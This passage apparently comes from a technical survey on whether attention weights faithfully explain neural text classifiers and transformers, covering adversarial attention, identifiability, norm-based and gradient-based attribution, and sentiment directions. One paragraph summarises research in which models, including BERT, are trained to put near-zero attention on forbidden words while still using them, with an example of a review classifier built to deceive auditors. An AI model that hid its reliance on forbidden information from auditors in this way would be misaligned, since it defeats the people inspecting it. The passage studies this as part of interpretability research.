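| IMDb, predicted negative | .37 | .30 | .65 |
| IMDb, predicted positive | .37 | .31 | .66 |

Without ties, a Kendall correlation of .40 means that two measures put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For .69, the share is about 85%. The averaging encoder does not mix words before the attention layer, so each attention weight applies to a single word. Its higher correlations support Jain and Wallace's suggestion that the lower correlations in recurrent models come from the way recurrent states mix words.

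They held the attention weights constant when they calculated the gradients, so the gradient scores leave out a word's influence on the weights. Leave-one-out scores include that influence, and they gave similar results. Unimportant words are ranked more or less at random, which could also lower the correlations. But this noise should have affected the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out as well, and on most datasets the two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

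Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the study convincing. Neely and colleagues were later more sceptical, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024). Neely and colleagues compared explanation methods on a recurrent model and DistilBERT, and concluded that agreement between methods should not count as a criterion unless the correct explanation is known.

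For their second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the positions of a text 100 times, kept the states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one position had originally received a large weight. For the hostile film review with heavy shading on *waste*, the median change in probability was 0.006. The main exception was predicting diabetes from hospital records, where shuffling often changed the prediction for patients with the disease, probably because a few specific terms identify them.

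They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative α̃, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha},\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lvert\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha})-\hat{y}(\alpha)\rvert\le 0.01$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.69 if they put weight on no words in common. The search often found alternative weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to 0.69. Such different alternatives were only slightly harder to find when an original weight was large.

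In the film review, the search moved the emphasis from *waste* to *was*, and the probability of a positive verdict stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. But their own explanation of the low correlations suggests that the state at *was* may contain information from *waste*. Both sets of weights would then draw on the same evidence, and the chart would mislead readers by attributing that evidence to the wrong word.

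Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. They also accept that a text may have several valid explanations, but say that a model should then highlight all of them.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

A less demanding test is whether attention correctly ranks the states that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those states represent. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero in trained classifiers and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They used three datasets of reviews and one of questions sorted by topic, each with five or ten classes. Their main model applies attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they changed only the sentence weights.

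With a linear output layer like theirs, the effect of removing one item can be written exactly. If m is the weighted average of the scores for a class, removing item t changes it by

$$\Delta m=\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(m-s_t)$$

A large weight has a large effect only if the item's score differs from the average. In the *a bad film* example, *bad* has a weight of 0.8, but its score and the average are both −3, so removing it does not change the prediction.

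The results fit this formula. Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal attention. But many large differences in attention made little difference to the output. In 8–12% of texts, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision while removing a random one did not, and in 84–90% neither removal changed it. Serrano and Smith partly attribute this to redundancy, since any of several sentences can be enough to identify the class, but they were surprised to see it in texts that often had ten or fewer sentences.

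They also removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but clearly more than ranking by the derivative of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mix in context, ranking by the derivative took fewer removals than ranking by attention in over half of the test texts. The derivative has an advantage because it distinguishes items that support the decision from items that oppose it. If attention ranks an opposing sentence first, removing that sentence strengthens the original decision.

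Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their conclusion is more moderate than Jain and Wallace's, but it concerns an easier task.

### Whether the model needs attention at all

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection is that some of the models in this debate barely depend on their attention layer. They retrained Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifiers with equal attention weights on all positions. This reduced the F1 score by less than .01 on two news-topic datasets, and they dropped those datasets, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The first two rows of the following table give the results for the four datasets they kept. The other rows come from a later test of the weights in a model that reads each word in isolation.

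| F1 score | SST | IMDb | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | .831 | .902 | .775 | .938 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | .822 | .879 | .706 | .899 |
| Isolated words, equal weights | .812 | .863 | .404 | .873 |
| Isolated words, own learned weights | .817 | .888 | .699 | .920 |
| Isolated words, recurrent model's weights | .824 | .905 | .753 | .931 |
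| Isolated words, adversary's weights | .592 | .700 | .503 | .932 |

They considered SST borderline. A difference of .009 could easily be due to chance in a test set of 1,725 sentences, so Jain and Wallace's results on SST may reflect the dataset more than attention in general.

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth and colleagues extended this comparison beyond classification. Using equal weights hardly affected performance on IMDb reviews, but lowered it much more in translation and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They warned that conclusions from text classification might not apply to such tasks. This makes sense because an average over a whole review still reflects its overall sentiment, but when a model compares two sentences, the important words in one depend on the other, and equal weights cannot select them.

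*Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) appears to describe the same study. It says the experiments covered models for single texts, models for pairs of texts and models with self-attention, which transformers use between positions of one text. It reports that the weights were essential to explaining the model's reasoning for pairs. It also mentions that people's assessments closely matched the weights, but this is evidence only of plausibility.

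### Alternative weights from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection is that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without changing the parameters that normally compute them. No single model would produce all of the altered outputs. The original weights, by contrast, come from a component trained together with the rest of the network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. The training objective favours predictions close to those of an ordinary model and attention weights far from that model's, and the same parameters have to work for every text. They found such models for the datasets in question, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. For a review that begins *brilliant and moving performances*, the ordinary model, Jain and Wallace's alternative weights and the adversarial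 model all gave a probability above 0.998 for the positive class.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were surprisingly similar on SST. On the diabetes task, they varied widely for patients without the disease, so extreme adversarial weights for those patients are less remarkable.

They then gave the different weights to a simple model that reads each word in isolation. This model did better with the ordinary recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself, which suggests that the recurrent model's weights identify informative words. On SST, the advantage was only .007. The adversary's weights did as well as the ordinary weights on the anaemia task but were less useful on the other three datasets. On SST and IMDb, they did worse than equal weights.

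The adversarial models made nearly the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so they had the information needed to make them, perhaps in the hidden states at uninformative words. The simple model receives only isolated words, so it could not recover that information. The low scores of .592 and .700 thus show that a recurrent model can predict well while giving high weights to unhelpful words. They also show that ordinary training tends to produce more helpful weights. For someone who has to explain an unfamiliar model, this is good evidence for using attention to find informative words but weaker evidence that the weights explain each prediction.

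Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. In the *a bad film* example, both sets of weights give the average of −3, and the model used only one of them. But it would be wrong to conclude from the first set that the verdict depended on *bad*, because the verdict stays the same with no weight on that word. Showing which positions a model used requires less evidence than showing that the prediction would have changed without them.

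Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found some support for using attention weights as explanations in recurrent models. They grouped the states in a dataset by attention rank, so that the most attended state of every text formed one group, and estimated how much information each group contained about the model's output. In recurrent models with additive attention, groups with higher attention tended to contain more information, even under adversarial training. The ranking was unreliable where weights were nearly equal.

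Their method pools all the texts, so it can show an overall tendency but not whether the weights on a single review are reliable. It also measures information that a state contains, whether or not the classifier uses it. Scaled dot-product attention, the third type they tested, did less well, and transformers use a version of it. However, they scored each state with a single learned vector for classification, whereas a transformer compares queries with keys.

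### Low weights on words that a model uses

A model can also be trained to give little attention to words it relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues selected words that models were not supposed to use and trained the models, including BERT, to give those words little attention. The models still relied on them. The researchers were concerned that this could mislead an auditor who inspects the weights to check whether a classifier uses forbidden information.

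For example, a film studio could train a review classifier to favour reviews that mention one of its actors while keeping the attention on the actor's name close to zero. In a recurrent network, the states at neighbouring words can carry information about the name to the output. In a transformer, other positions can pick up this information in a lower layer, and even a small weight can pass on a lot of it if the value vector is large. LAT, rollout and flow, which trace attention through the layers, might reveal the lower-layer route, but they would miss a large value vector because they use only the weights.

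Pruthi and colleagues' result is stronger than showing that alternative weights exist for individual texts, because their weights are the actual weights of working models. Although the result does not show that ordinary training produces such models, it means we cannot conclude from low attention to a word that a model ignores it.

### From recurrent models to transformers

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all changed a single layer of weights just before the output. Wu and colleagues' local attention layer is in the same place, so the counting argument applies to it too. With 19 tokens, the local weights have 18 free dimensions. Fixing the five class probabilities imposes four constraints, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the local weights can normally vary in 14 dimensions without changing the prediction. Since LAT starts from these weights, one prediction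 can have many traces.

The experiments do not transfer as easily to the layers below. Changing the attention weights in one layer of a transformer also changes the vectors from which later layers compute their own weights, whereas the recurrent experiments held everything else constant.

Lopardo and colleagues describe two studies of transformers on simplified tasks that support the same conclusion as the results from recurrent models. Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski (2024) trained transformers on strings of nested brackets and found that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random while accuracy stays high. Li, Li and Risteski (2023) studied how transformers learn topics from text and found that even with equal attention weights, a model came close to the best possible result because its other parts compensated.

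Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since updated to include papers from 2025, still describes it as a debate.

### When a head's output does not determine its weights

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical argument, specific to transformers, about whether attention weights are identifiable. The weights are identifiable if only one set of them could have produced a head's output. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) restates the argument, which requires only linear algebra.

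Suppose a head attends to n tokens. Its weights at one position form a row α of n numbers, and the value vectors form a matrix V with n rows and d columns. The head's output at that position is αV. If a change u in the weights satisfies uV = 0, then

$$(\alpha+u)V=\alpha V+uV=\alpha V$$

and the output stays exactly the same. All such changes together form a null space. The condition uV = 0 consists of d equations for n unknown numbers, so

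$$\dim\{u:uV=0\}\ \ge\ n-d$$

The new weights must also add up to 1, which adds the equation Σu = 0 and can remove one more dimension. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any remaining direction gives another valid set of weights. If at least one such direction remains, there are infinitely many alternatives, and they all leave everything the model computes after this head unchanged, including the prediction.

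The argument applies to full reviews but not to most single sentences. In the original transformer, each head has 64 dimensions. For an IMDb review of 179 words, with one token per word, the null space has at least 179 − 64 = 115 dimensions, or 114 after the sum constraint. For an SST sentence of 19 words, there are 64 equations for 19 unknowns. The only solution is normally u = 0, so the weights are identifiable unless the value vectors happen to be linearly dependent.

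Even for long texts, the alternatives may not differ much. Most weights in a long review are small, and a weight of 0.001 can fall by at most 0.001. The head may also be unable to produce the alternatives. With the keys fixed, a query of 64 numbers determines the weights at a position, and the output also has 64 numbers. A small change in the query will normally change the output, so the head cannot move freely through the 114 dimensions by adjusting its query. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to freely chosen weights also applies here.

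### Effective attention and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention to remove the ambiguity. It keeps only the component of the weights that is orthogonal to the null space, so all weights that give the same head output have the same effective attention.

For example, take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Effective attention is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in both cases. The first token gets 0 because its value is 0. These numbers add up to 0.6 rather than 1, and in other examples some of them are negative, so they can't be read as shares of attention.

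Naim and Asher object that people cannot easily interpret such numbers. Their alternative, efficient attention, also requires changes to add up to 0 and removes only the part of the weights that meets both conditions. In the example, it gives one third to each token for both sets of weights. They claim that efficient attention always consists of shares between 0 and 1 and that it restores the link between weights and predictions. They conclude that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation fail.

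The first claim is wrong. With the same three values, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give efficient attention of about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. These numbers add up to 1 and produce the correct output, but one is negative, so the paper's proof that this cannot happen must contain an error.

The second claim confuses a head's output with the model's prediction. Efficient attention is the same for two sets of weights that produce the same weighted sum of vectors. Jain and Wallace required only the same final probability, which many sums can produce. In the *a bad film* example, the weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, 0, 0.5 give different sums if the three state vectors are linearly independent. Efficient attention then leaves both sets unchanged, so the prediction still has two explanations.

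Naim and Asher tested their method on Wiegreffe and Pinter's recurrent design but not on full transformers. Replacing the weights with efficient attention changed the predictions only slightly, as follows from the algebra. They also report that ordinary and adversarial models have practically the same efficient attention, but their figures give this only mixed support. On IMDb, by one of their distance measures, the two models differ by 0.03 in their predictions and 0.33 in their efficient weights.

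In their last experiment, the researchers replaced each weight α with 1 − α and found that the predictions changed. This is weak evidence that different weights lead to different predictions. In a text of 179 words, the new weights add up to 178, and the projection preserves that total. Unless the researchers rescaled the weights, which they do not mention, the output layer received far larger inputs than any valid set of weights could produce.

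### Exact formulas for a one-layer transformer

Lopardo and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing alternative weights by deriving what different explanation methods compute in a simple sentiment model. It has one layer of attention heads, and a linear output layer reads the result at the classification token. Let c_t be the contribution that token t would make to the output if it had all the weight. With one head, the output f is the weighted average of these contributions. Multiplying Lopardo and colleagues' gradient by the token's embedding gives the gradient × input score:

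$$G_t=\alpha_t\left[c_t+\frac{q\cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(c_t-f)\right]$$

Here q is the classification token's query, k_t is the key of token t, and d is their dimension. The first term is the content that the token supplies. The second reflects the token's influence on the attention weights. If the token's contribution is above the average, giving it more attention raises the output.

Attention and gradients can correlate because the weight multiplies the whole expression in the formula. But the weight alone leaves out the other terms, so a word with a weight of 0.5 may look prominent on a chart yet receive a score of 0 if its contribution and the average are both 0.

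They derived a similar formula for LIME, using a version that replaces words with an unknown-word token instead of deleting them. In a long text without repeated words, the LIME score of token t is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t c_t-\alpha_u c_u\right)$$

where α_u and c_u are the weight and contribution of an unknown-word token in the same place. Suppose *popular* has a weight of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.1, *questionable* has a weight of 0.3 and a contribution of −2, and the unknown-word token contributes nothing. Attention ranks *popular* first, but the LIME scores are 0.075 and −0.9. Something similar happened in a real text that Lopardo and colleagues use as an illustration. Average and maximum attention both ranked *popular* first, and none of the other methods did. All the methods gave *questionable* a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input showed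 that it counted against a positive label.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradient-based methods provide more useful explanations than attention weights. In this model, this is because both methods use the weight together with the content it multiplies. However, the model has no residual connections or feed-forward parts, and the formulas do not extend directly to several layers. The researchers also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads, which reached 82% accuracy on IMDb. For one negative review, they compared LIME scores with average first-layer attention. The correlation was −.42, or .67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. Words with more attention tended to have larger effects in that review, but the weights could not show that many of these effects were negative.

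## What attention weights leave out of the computation

An attention weight gives the share of a position's content that a head passes on, but not how much content there is. Residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers then change the result in ways the weights don't reflect. When researchers include the residual connection and normalisation in their analysis of film-review sentences in BERT, other words account for only about 18% of what an attention block produces at a position. In a larger generative model, part of a review's sentiment is stored at its commas.

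### The length of what a head passes on

A head's output at position i is a weighted sum of transformed vectors:

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

The function f turns the content x of a position into a value vector and multiplies it by the head's part of the output matrix. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measure a token's contribution by the norm, or length, of this vector multiplied by the attention weight α, written ‖αf(x)‖. They call this norm-based analysis.

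Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.9 to the separator, a token that BERT adds at the end of a text, and 0.1 to *gripping*. The transformed vectors are (0.3, 0.4) for the separator and (3, 4) for *gripping*, whose lengths are 0.5 and 5. Multiplying each vector by its weight gives lengths of 0.45 and 0.50, so *gripping* contributes slightly more than the separator even though it has a ninth of the weight.

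Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If later layers used only the first of the two numbers, a vector of (0, 5) for *gripping* would have the same length but no effect on the label. Two contributions that point in opposite directions can also cancel out, even if both are long.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to the pretrained BERT and the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The lengths of the transformed vectors typically differed from the average for their head by about 22%. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For ordinary words, length had almost no relationship with attention weight (a rank correlation of −.06). For separators, the correlation was −.69, so the more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was also negative, but weaker, for the classification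 token (−.34) and for commas and full stops (−.25).

Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of .75 with the length of its vector, but only .06 with its attention weight. A chart of the weights therefore makes *the* look more important relative to *gripping* than it is in the head's output.

The measure also improved word alignment in translation, the task for which Bahdanau and colleagues first plotted attention. Earlier studies had found that attention weights in transformers gave noisy alignments between source and target words. In the 2020 study's German–English system, choosing the source word with the longest product instead of the largest weight gave more accurate alignments.

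### Attention sinks

Separators in BERT are attention sinks, positions that receive much attention while contributing little content. The first token has this role in GPT-2.

Sinks may arise because the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no word in the text is relevant to what the head does. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT then puts the weight on the separator, which is present in every input, so that the head adds almost nothing. They had found that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions of hidden words. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this explanation, because a large weight on a short vector can have little effect. If the weights could add up to less than 1, a head could produce a small output without a sink.

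A traced score can end almost entirely on a sink, even though that token has little content. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, any score that reaches the first token stays there. Suppose every other position gave this token 57% of its attention in every layer, the average that Vig and Belinkov measured. Tracing from the last position by LAT's rule would then leave all the other tokens together with 0.43¹², or 0.004%, of the score. With rollout's residual term, they would keep 0.715¹², or about 1.8%. These figures are illustrative, because actual heads vary.

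In BERT, a separator token that acts as a sink can also distort the scores of real words. The separator can attend to any position, so a trace that reaches it continues to the words it attends to in the layer below. Those words receive large scores even though the separator passed on little of their content. Hiding separators in the final chart does not correct these scores.

### How much a layer mixes

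Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to the whole attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The block consists of the heads, the residual connection around them and the normalisation that follows. The residual connection is easy to include because it only adds a vector. Normalisation looks harder, but if its input y is a sum of parts y_j, its output is also a sum:

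$$\text{LN}(y)=\sum_j\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here m(y_j) is the mean of the numbers in part j, s(y) is the standard deviation of the numbers in the total, γ and β are learned parameters, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The split is exact once s(y) is known, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and every part is divided by s(y).

The researchers then divided the block's output at each position into the part that comes from other positions and the part that comes from the position itself, either through attention or through the residual connection. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

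$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\text{from other positions}\rVert}{\lVert\text{from other positions}\rVert+\lVert\text{from position }i\rVert}$$

The following averages are for the pretrained BERT on 872 sentences from SST-2.

| Included in the calculation | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 92.5% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 80.3% |
| Weights and an equal residual share, as in rollout | 46.3% |
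| Weights, transformed vectors and actual residual | 22.5% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.5% |

Judging by attention weights alone, nearly everything at a position comes from elsewhere. Rollout's assumption of equal shares lowers the ratio to 46.3%, still two and a half times the figure for the whole block. The difference grows over the layers. If the ratios were exact shares, 8.6% (0.815¹²) of a word's content would stay at its own position through all 12 attention blocks, compared with 0.06% (0.537¹²) under rollout's assumption. These figures are rough because vector lengths do not add up like shares and the calculation leaves out the feed-forward parts. Even so, the labels on a high-layer chart of BERT seem to describe the content of the positions better than rollout implies.

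The 2021 study found that the ratio is low because the transformation f tends to shrink vectors in BERT, large weights often go to short vectors, and the learned scaling in the normalisation further reduces the contribution from attention. The ratio was stable across 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, averaging 17.5% on Wikipedia text with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Smaller models mixed more, with a ratio of 37% for a two-layer BERT and 15% for a 24-layer one.

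A low mixing ratio may also explain why disabling heads often reduces performance so little, as in Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments. Making one head's weights equal changes only a fraction of a contribution that is already small. But a small contribution can still reverse the sentiment. For example, attention might add to the vector at *dull* only the information that *not* precedes it, which may change the vector's length very little.

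Rare words took in less from their context than common ones. On SST-2, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its mixing ratio was −.42. A position labelled *gripping* is thus more likely than one labelled *the* to represent mainly its own word. In the smaller BERT models, this relationship disappeared or reversed.

### Tracing fuller contributions through all layers

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combines these contributions over the whole network. It includes the residual connection around the feed-forward part and the normalisation after it. It leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward part, whose output can't be split exactly among the input tokens because its activation function is nonlinear. It builds a matrix of contribution lengths for each layer and multiplies the matrices together as in rollout, but without adding an identity matrix, because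 the lengths already include the residual connections.

They fine-tuned BERT and compared the scores at the classification token with gradient × input, using the version that takes the length of the resulting vector. The table shows average rank correlations for SST-2 and HateXplain, a hate speech detection dataset. All rows multiply matrices across layers as rollout does, and differ only in what the matrices contain.

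| Contents of each layer's matrix | SST-2 | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −.11 | .12 |
| Weights and equal residual share (standard rollout) | −.24 | .13 |
| Weights and measured residual share | .19 | .53 |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | .44 | .43 |
| Lengths and equal residual share | .48 | .48 |
| Lengths with actual residual | .73 | .66 |
| The same with first normalisation | −.21 | .08 |
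| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | .77 | .72 |

On SST-2, standard rollout tended to rank words in the opposite order from gradient × input. Replacing the weights with vector lengths improved agreement the most, and replacing the assumed residual share with the actual one also improved it a lot. However, including only the first of a layer's two normalisations reduced the correlation from .73 to −.21, and adding the second raised it to .77. A more complete account of the network can therefore be much worse than a simpler one if it leaves out a component that offsets one it includes.

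These correlations show that GlobEnc resembles gradient × input, but not that it is faithful. However, gradient × input did much better than rollout in Ali and colleagues' tests on SST-2, so the resemblance is indirect evidence in GlobEnc's favour. The comparison probably also includes the classification and separator tokens, whose ranks could account for part of the differences in short sentences.

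Modarressi and colleagues justify their method, GlobEnc, partly by its speed. For 256 sentences from SST-2, a gradient-based map of every layer took about two hours, while all the methods in the table together took five seconds. But getting only one score per word from gradient × input takes a single forward and backward pass. Unlike the scores from GlobEnc and rollout, that score also depends on the predicted class.

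Value zeroing, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues used in their translation experiments, avoids splitting vectors into parts. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method, and *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applied it to the question of which words a model uses to resolve grammatical relations. In one layer at a time, the method compares the target position's vector with and without the value vector of token j:

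$$C_{i\leftarrow j}=1-\cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\text{without }j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, so a larger C means token j has more influence on position i. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. The method keeps the token in the text and leaves its key unchanged, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same. Because the comparison uses the layer's finished vector, it can include the feed-forward part that GlobEnc leaves out. The comparison also detects changes in direction, which lengths miss, but it counts every change of direction equally, whether or not the change affects the label.

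*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that value zeroing did better than earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, all on encoder models. The paper acknowledges that none of these evaluations is definitive, since nobody has a correct record of what happens inside a model.

### Sentiment stored at commas and names

All these methods ask how much one position contributes to another. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, asked where the sentiment itself is, using GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of generative models. They began with template reviews of the form *I thought this movie was…*, completed with an adjective and a verb that were both positive or both negative. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average vector at the negative adjectives from the average at the positive ones:

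$$d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}a_p-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}a_n$$

Here a is the hidden state at an adjective, and P and N are the sets of positive and negative examples. The difference d is a direction in activation space, the space of all possible hidden states. How far a hidden state lies along this direction measures its sentiment. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities of .73 to .99. Their similarities with random directions were at most .02.

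The direction responded to context as well as to individual words. In 27 examples of negation, such as *You never fail*, the researchers compared the sentiment at the negated word in the first and tenth layers. The sentiment changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they found the direction. By the tenth layer, the position labelled *fail* could therefore represent something positive. An attention chart that highlights this position would direct a reader to the negative word, even though later layers receive a positive meaning from it.

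Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction by pairing positive and negative phrases from SST and exchanging only the component of their hidden states along that direction. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, this reversed 53.5% of the predictions, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. They had trained this direction to change the model's output on the template reviews. The directions from the four simpler methods may be similar to it, but they reversed only 12% to 17% of the SST predictions.

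Tigges and colleagues then traced how sentiment reaches the output in GPT-2. Some heads attended directly from the last token to the emotional words. Others gathered the sentiment at the second occurrence of *movie*, near the end of the prompt, where later heads read it. They call it summarisation when a model collects information about a phrase at a position that has no sentiment of its own.

The pattern was clearer in stories about two people, such as one in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, important heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about the person in question. They wrote the information to the repeated name and the word *feels*, where later heads read it.

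The researchers tested this by replacing the value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping the attention weights fixed. Replacing the vectors at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 38%, and replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37%. In a version with full stops, the punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text separated the preferences from the question. Replacing the vectors at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the phrases when no text was added, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens were added.

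In the test on natural text, Tigges and colleagues asked the larger Pythia model to classify the sentiment of SST reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment component from the hidden states in every layer.

| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in preference for the correct label |
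|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole comma vector replaced by an average comma | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions removed at every token | over 99% | under 1% |

Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so the original accuracy was 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere eliminated 38 of those points (76%), and removing it only at commas eliminated 18 (36%). The paper concludes that commas carry nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction. Measured by the model's preference for the correct label, however, they account for 18 of 71 points, or about a quarter. The effect is substantial by either measure, especially since commas in ordinary reviews do not always follow an emotional phrase.

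These results undermine the assumption that attention to a position is attention to the word there. In *a slow start, but gripping*, a large weight on the comma could mean that the head is using the judgement in *a slow start*. A reader would probably dismiss the comma as punctuation, and some charts hide such tokens. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that commas in BERT often receive large weights and contribute little. The weight alone cannot distinguish such a comma from one that stores sentiment. Tigges and colleagues therefore also multiplied the weights by the lengths of the value vectors, and the heads in the party stories still favoured the commas.

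Tracing attention from the comma back to the words it attended to in lower layers can partly solve this problem, but the weights in those layers may be just as misleading. Deleting the comma wouldn't show whether the model uses the information stored there, because the model would process the shortened review from the beginning and could gather the sentiment at another token. Changing the hidden state at the comma tests this on the original text.

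The emotion vectors in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* support the idea that newer models have a sentiment direction, but they don't show whether commas store sentiment.

### Attention combined with gradients

Attention weights may still be useful as one part of an attribution method. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to it. They replace negative derivatives with zero, then average the products over all layers and heads:

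$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}\odot\max\left(0,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

The head's output formula shows why this should help. Since the output is a sum of weights times transformed vectors, the derivative with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=f(x_j)\cdot\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial y_i}$$

The derivative therefore takes into account the transformed vector, which the weight leaves out, and counts only the part of the vector that affects the class score. If the score in the *gripping* example depended only on the first number, with a derivative of 1, the products would be 0.27 for the separator and 0.30 for *gripping*. If the vector for *gripping* were (0, 5), its product would be 0, although the vector's length would still be 5.

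Eggen and colleagues turn M into word scores with Shapley values, which divide a joint payoff among the words. In their best version, the payoff is the sum of the entries in M for the classification token's attention to the included words. As they point out, each word's Shapley value is then proportional to its own entry, so the Shapley values rank the words in the same order as the entries.

The scores were tested on BERT classifiers by masking the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. SHAP, a widely used method for comparison, estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words.

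| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDb, compr. | IMDb, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .070 | .279 | .039 | .302 |
| Attention from classification token | .134 | .221 | .133 | .237 |
| Attention × gradient, all positions | .152 | .191 | .115 | .229 |
| Attention × gradient from classification token | .227 | .153 | .236 | .208 |
| SHAP | .219 | .149 | .178 | .179 |

On SST-2, multiplying the classification token's attention by the gradient performed about as well as SHAP. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many runs of the model. On IMDb, each method did better on one of the two measures. Without the gradient, attention from the classification token was still clearly better than a random order, and it beat the gradient method that adds up all positions on comprehensiveness for IMDb. So choosing the position that feeds the classifier can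 matter as much as adding gradients.

The method cannot show that a word counted against the predicted class, because it discards negative derivatives. Eggen and colleagues also note that it assumes relevant information reaches the output mainly through attention. This assumption is weaker for a model whose residual connections and feed-forward layers contribute much to the output.

### Explainers trained on attention patterns

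Another approach is to learn from examples which attention patterns go with important words. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network called ExpNet to do this without changing BERT. For each token, ExpNet receives two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the classification token to that token and one in the opposite direction. A hidden layer of 16 units combines these 24 weights into a probability that a person would mark the token as important.

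Mihaila trained ExpNet on rationales from two tasks and tested it on a third. For the SST-2 test, the training examples came from hate speech detection and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The F1 scores below measure overlap with the SST-2 rationales.

| Method | F1 on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| ExpNet | .398 |
| Best gradient-weighted attention method | .350 |
| LIME | .347 |
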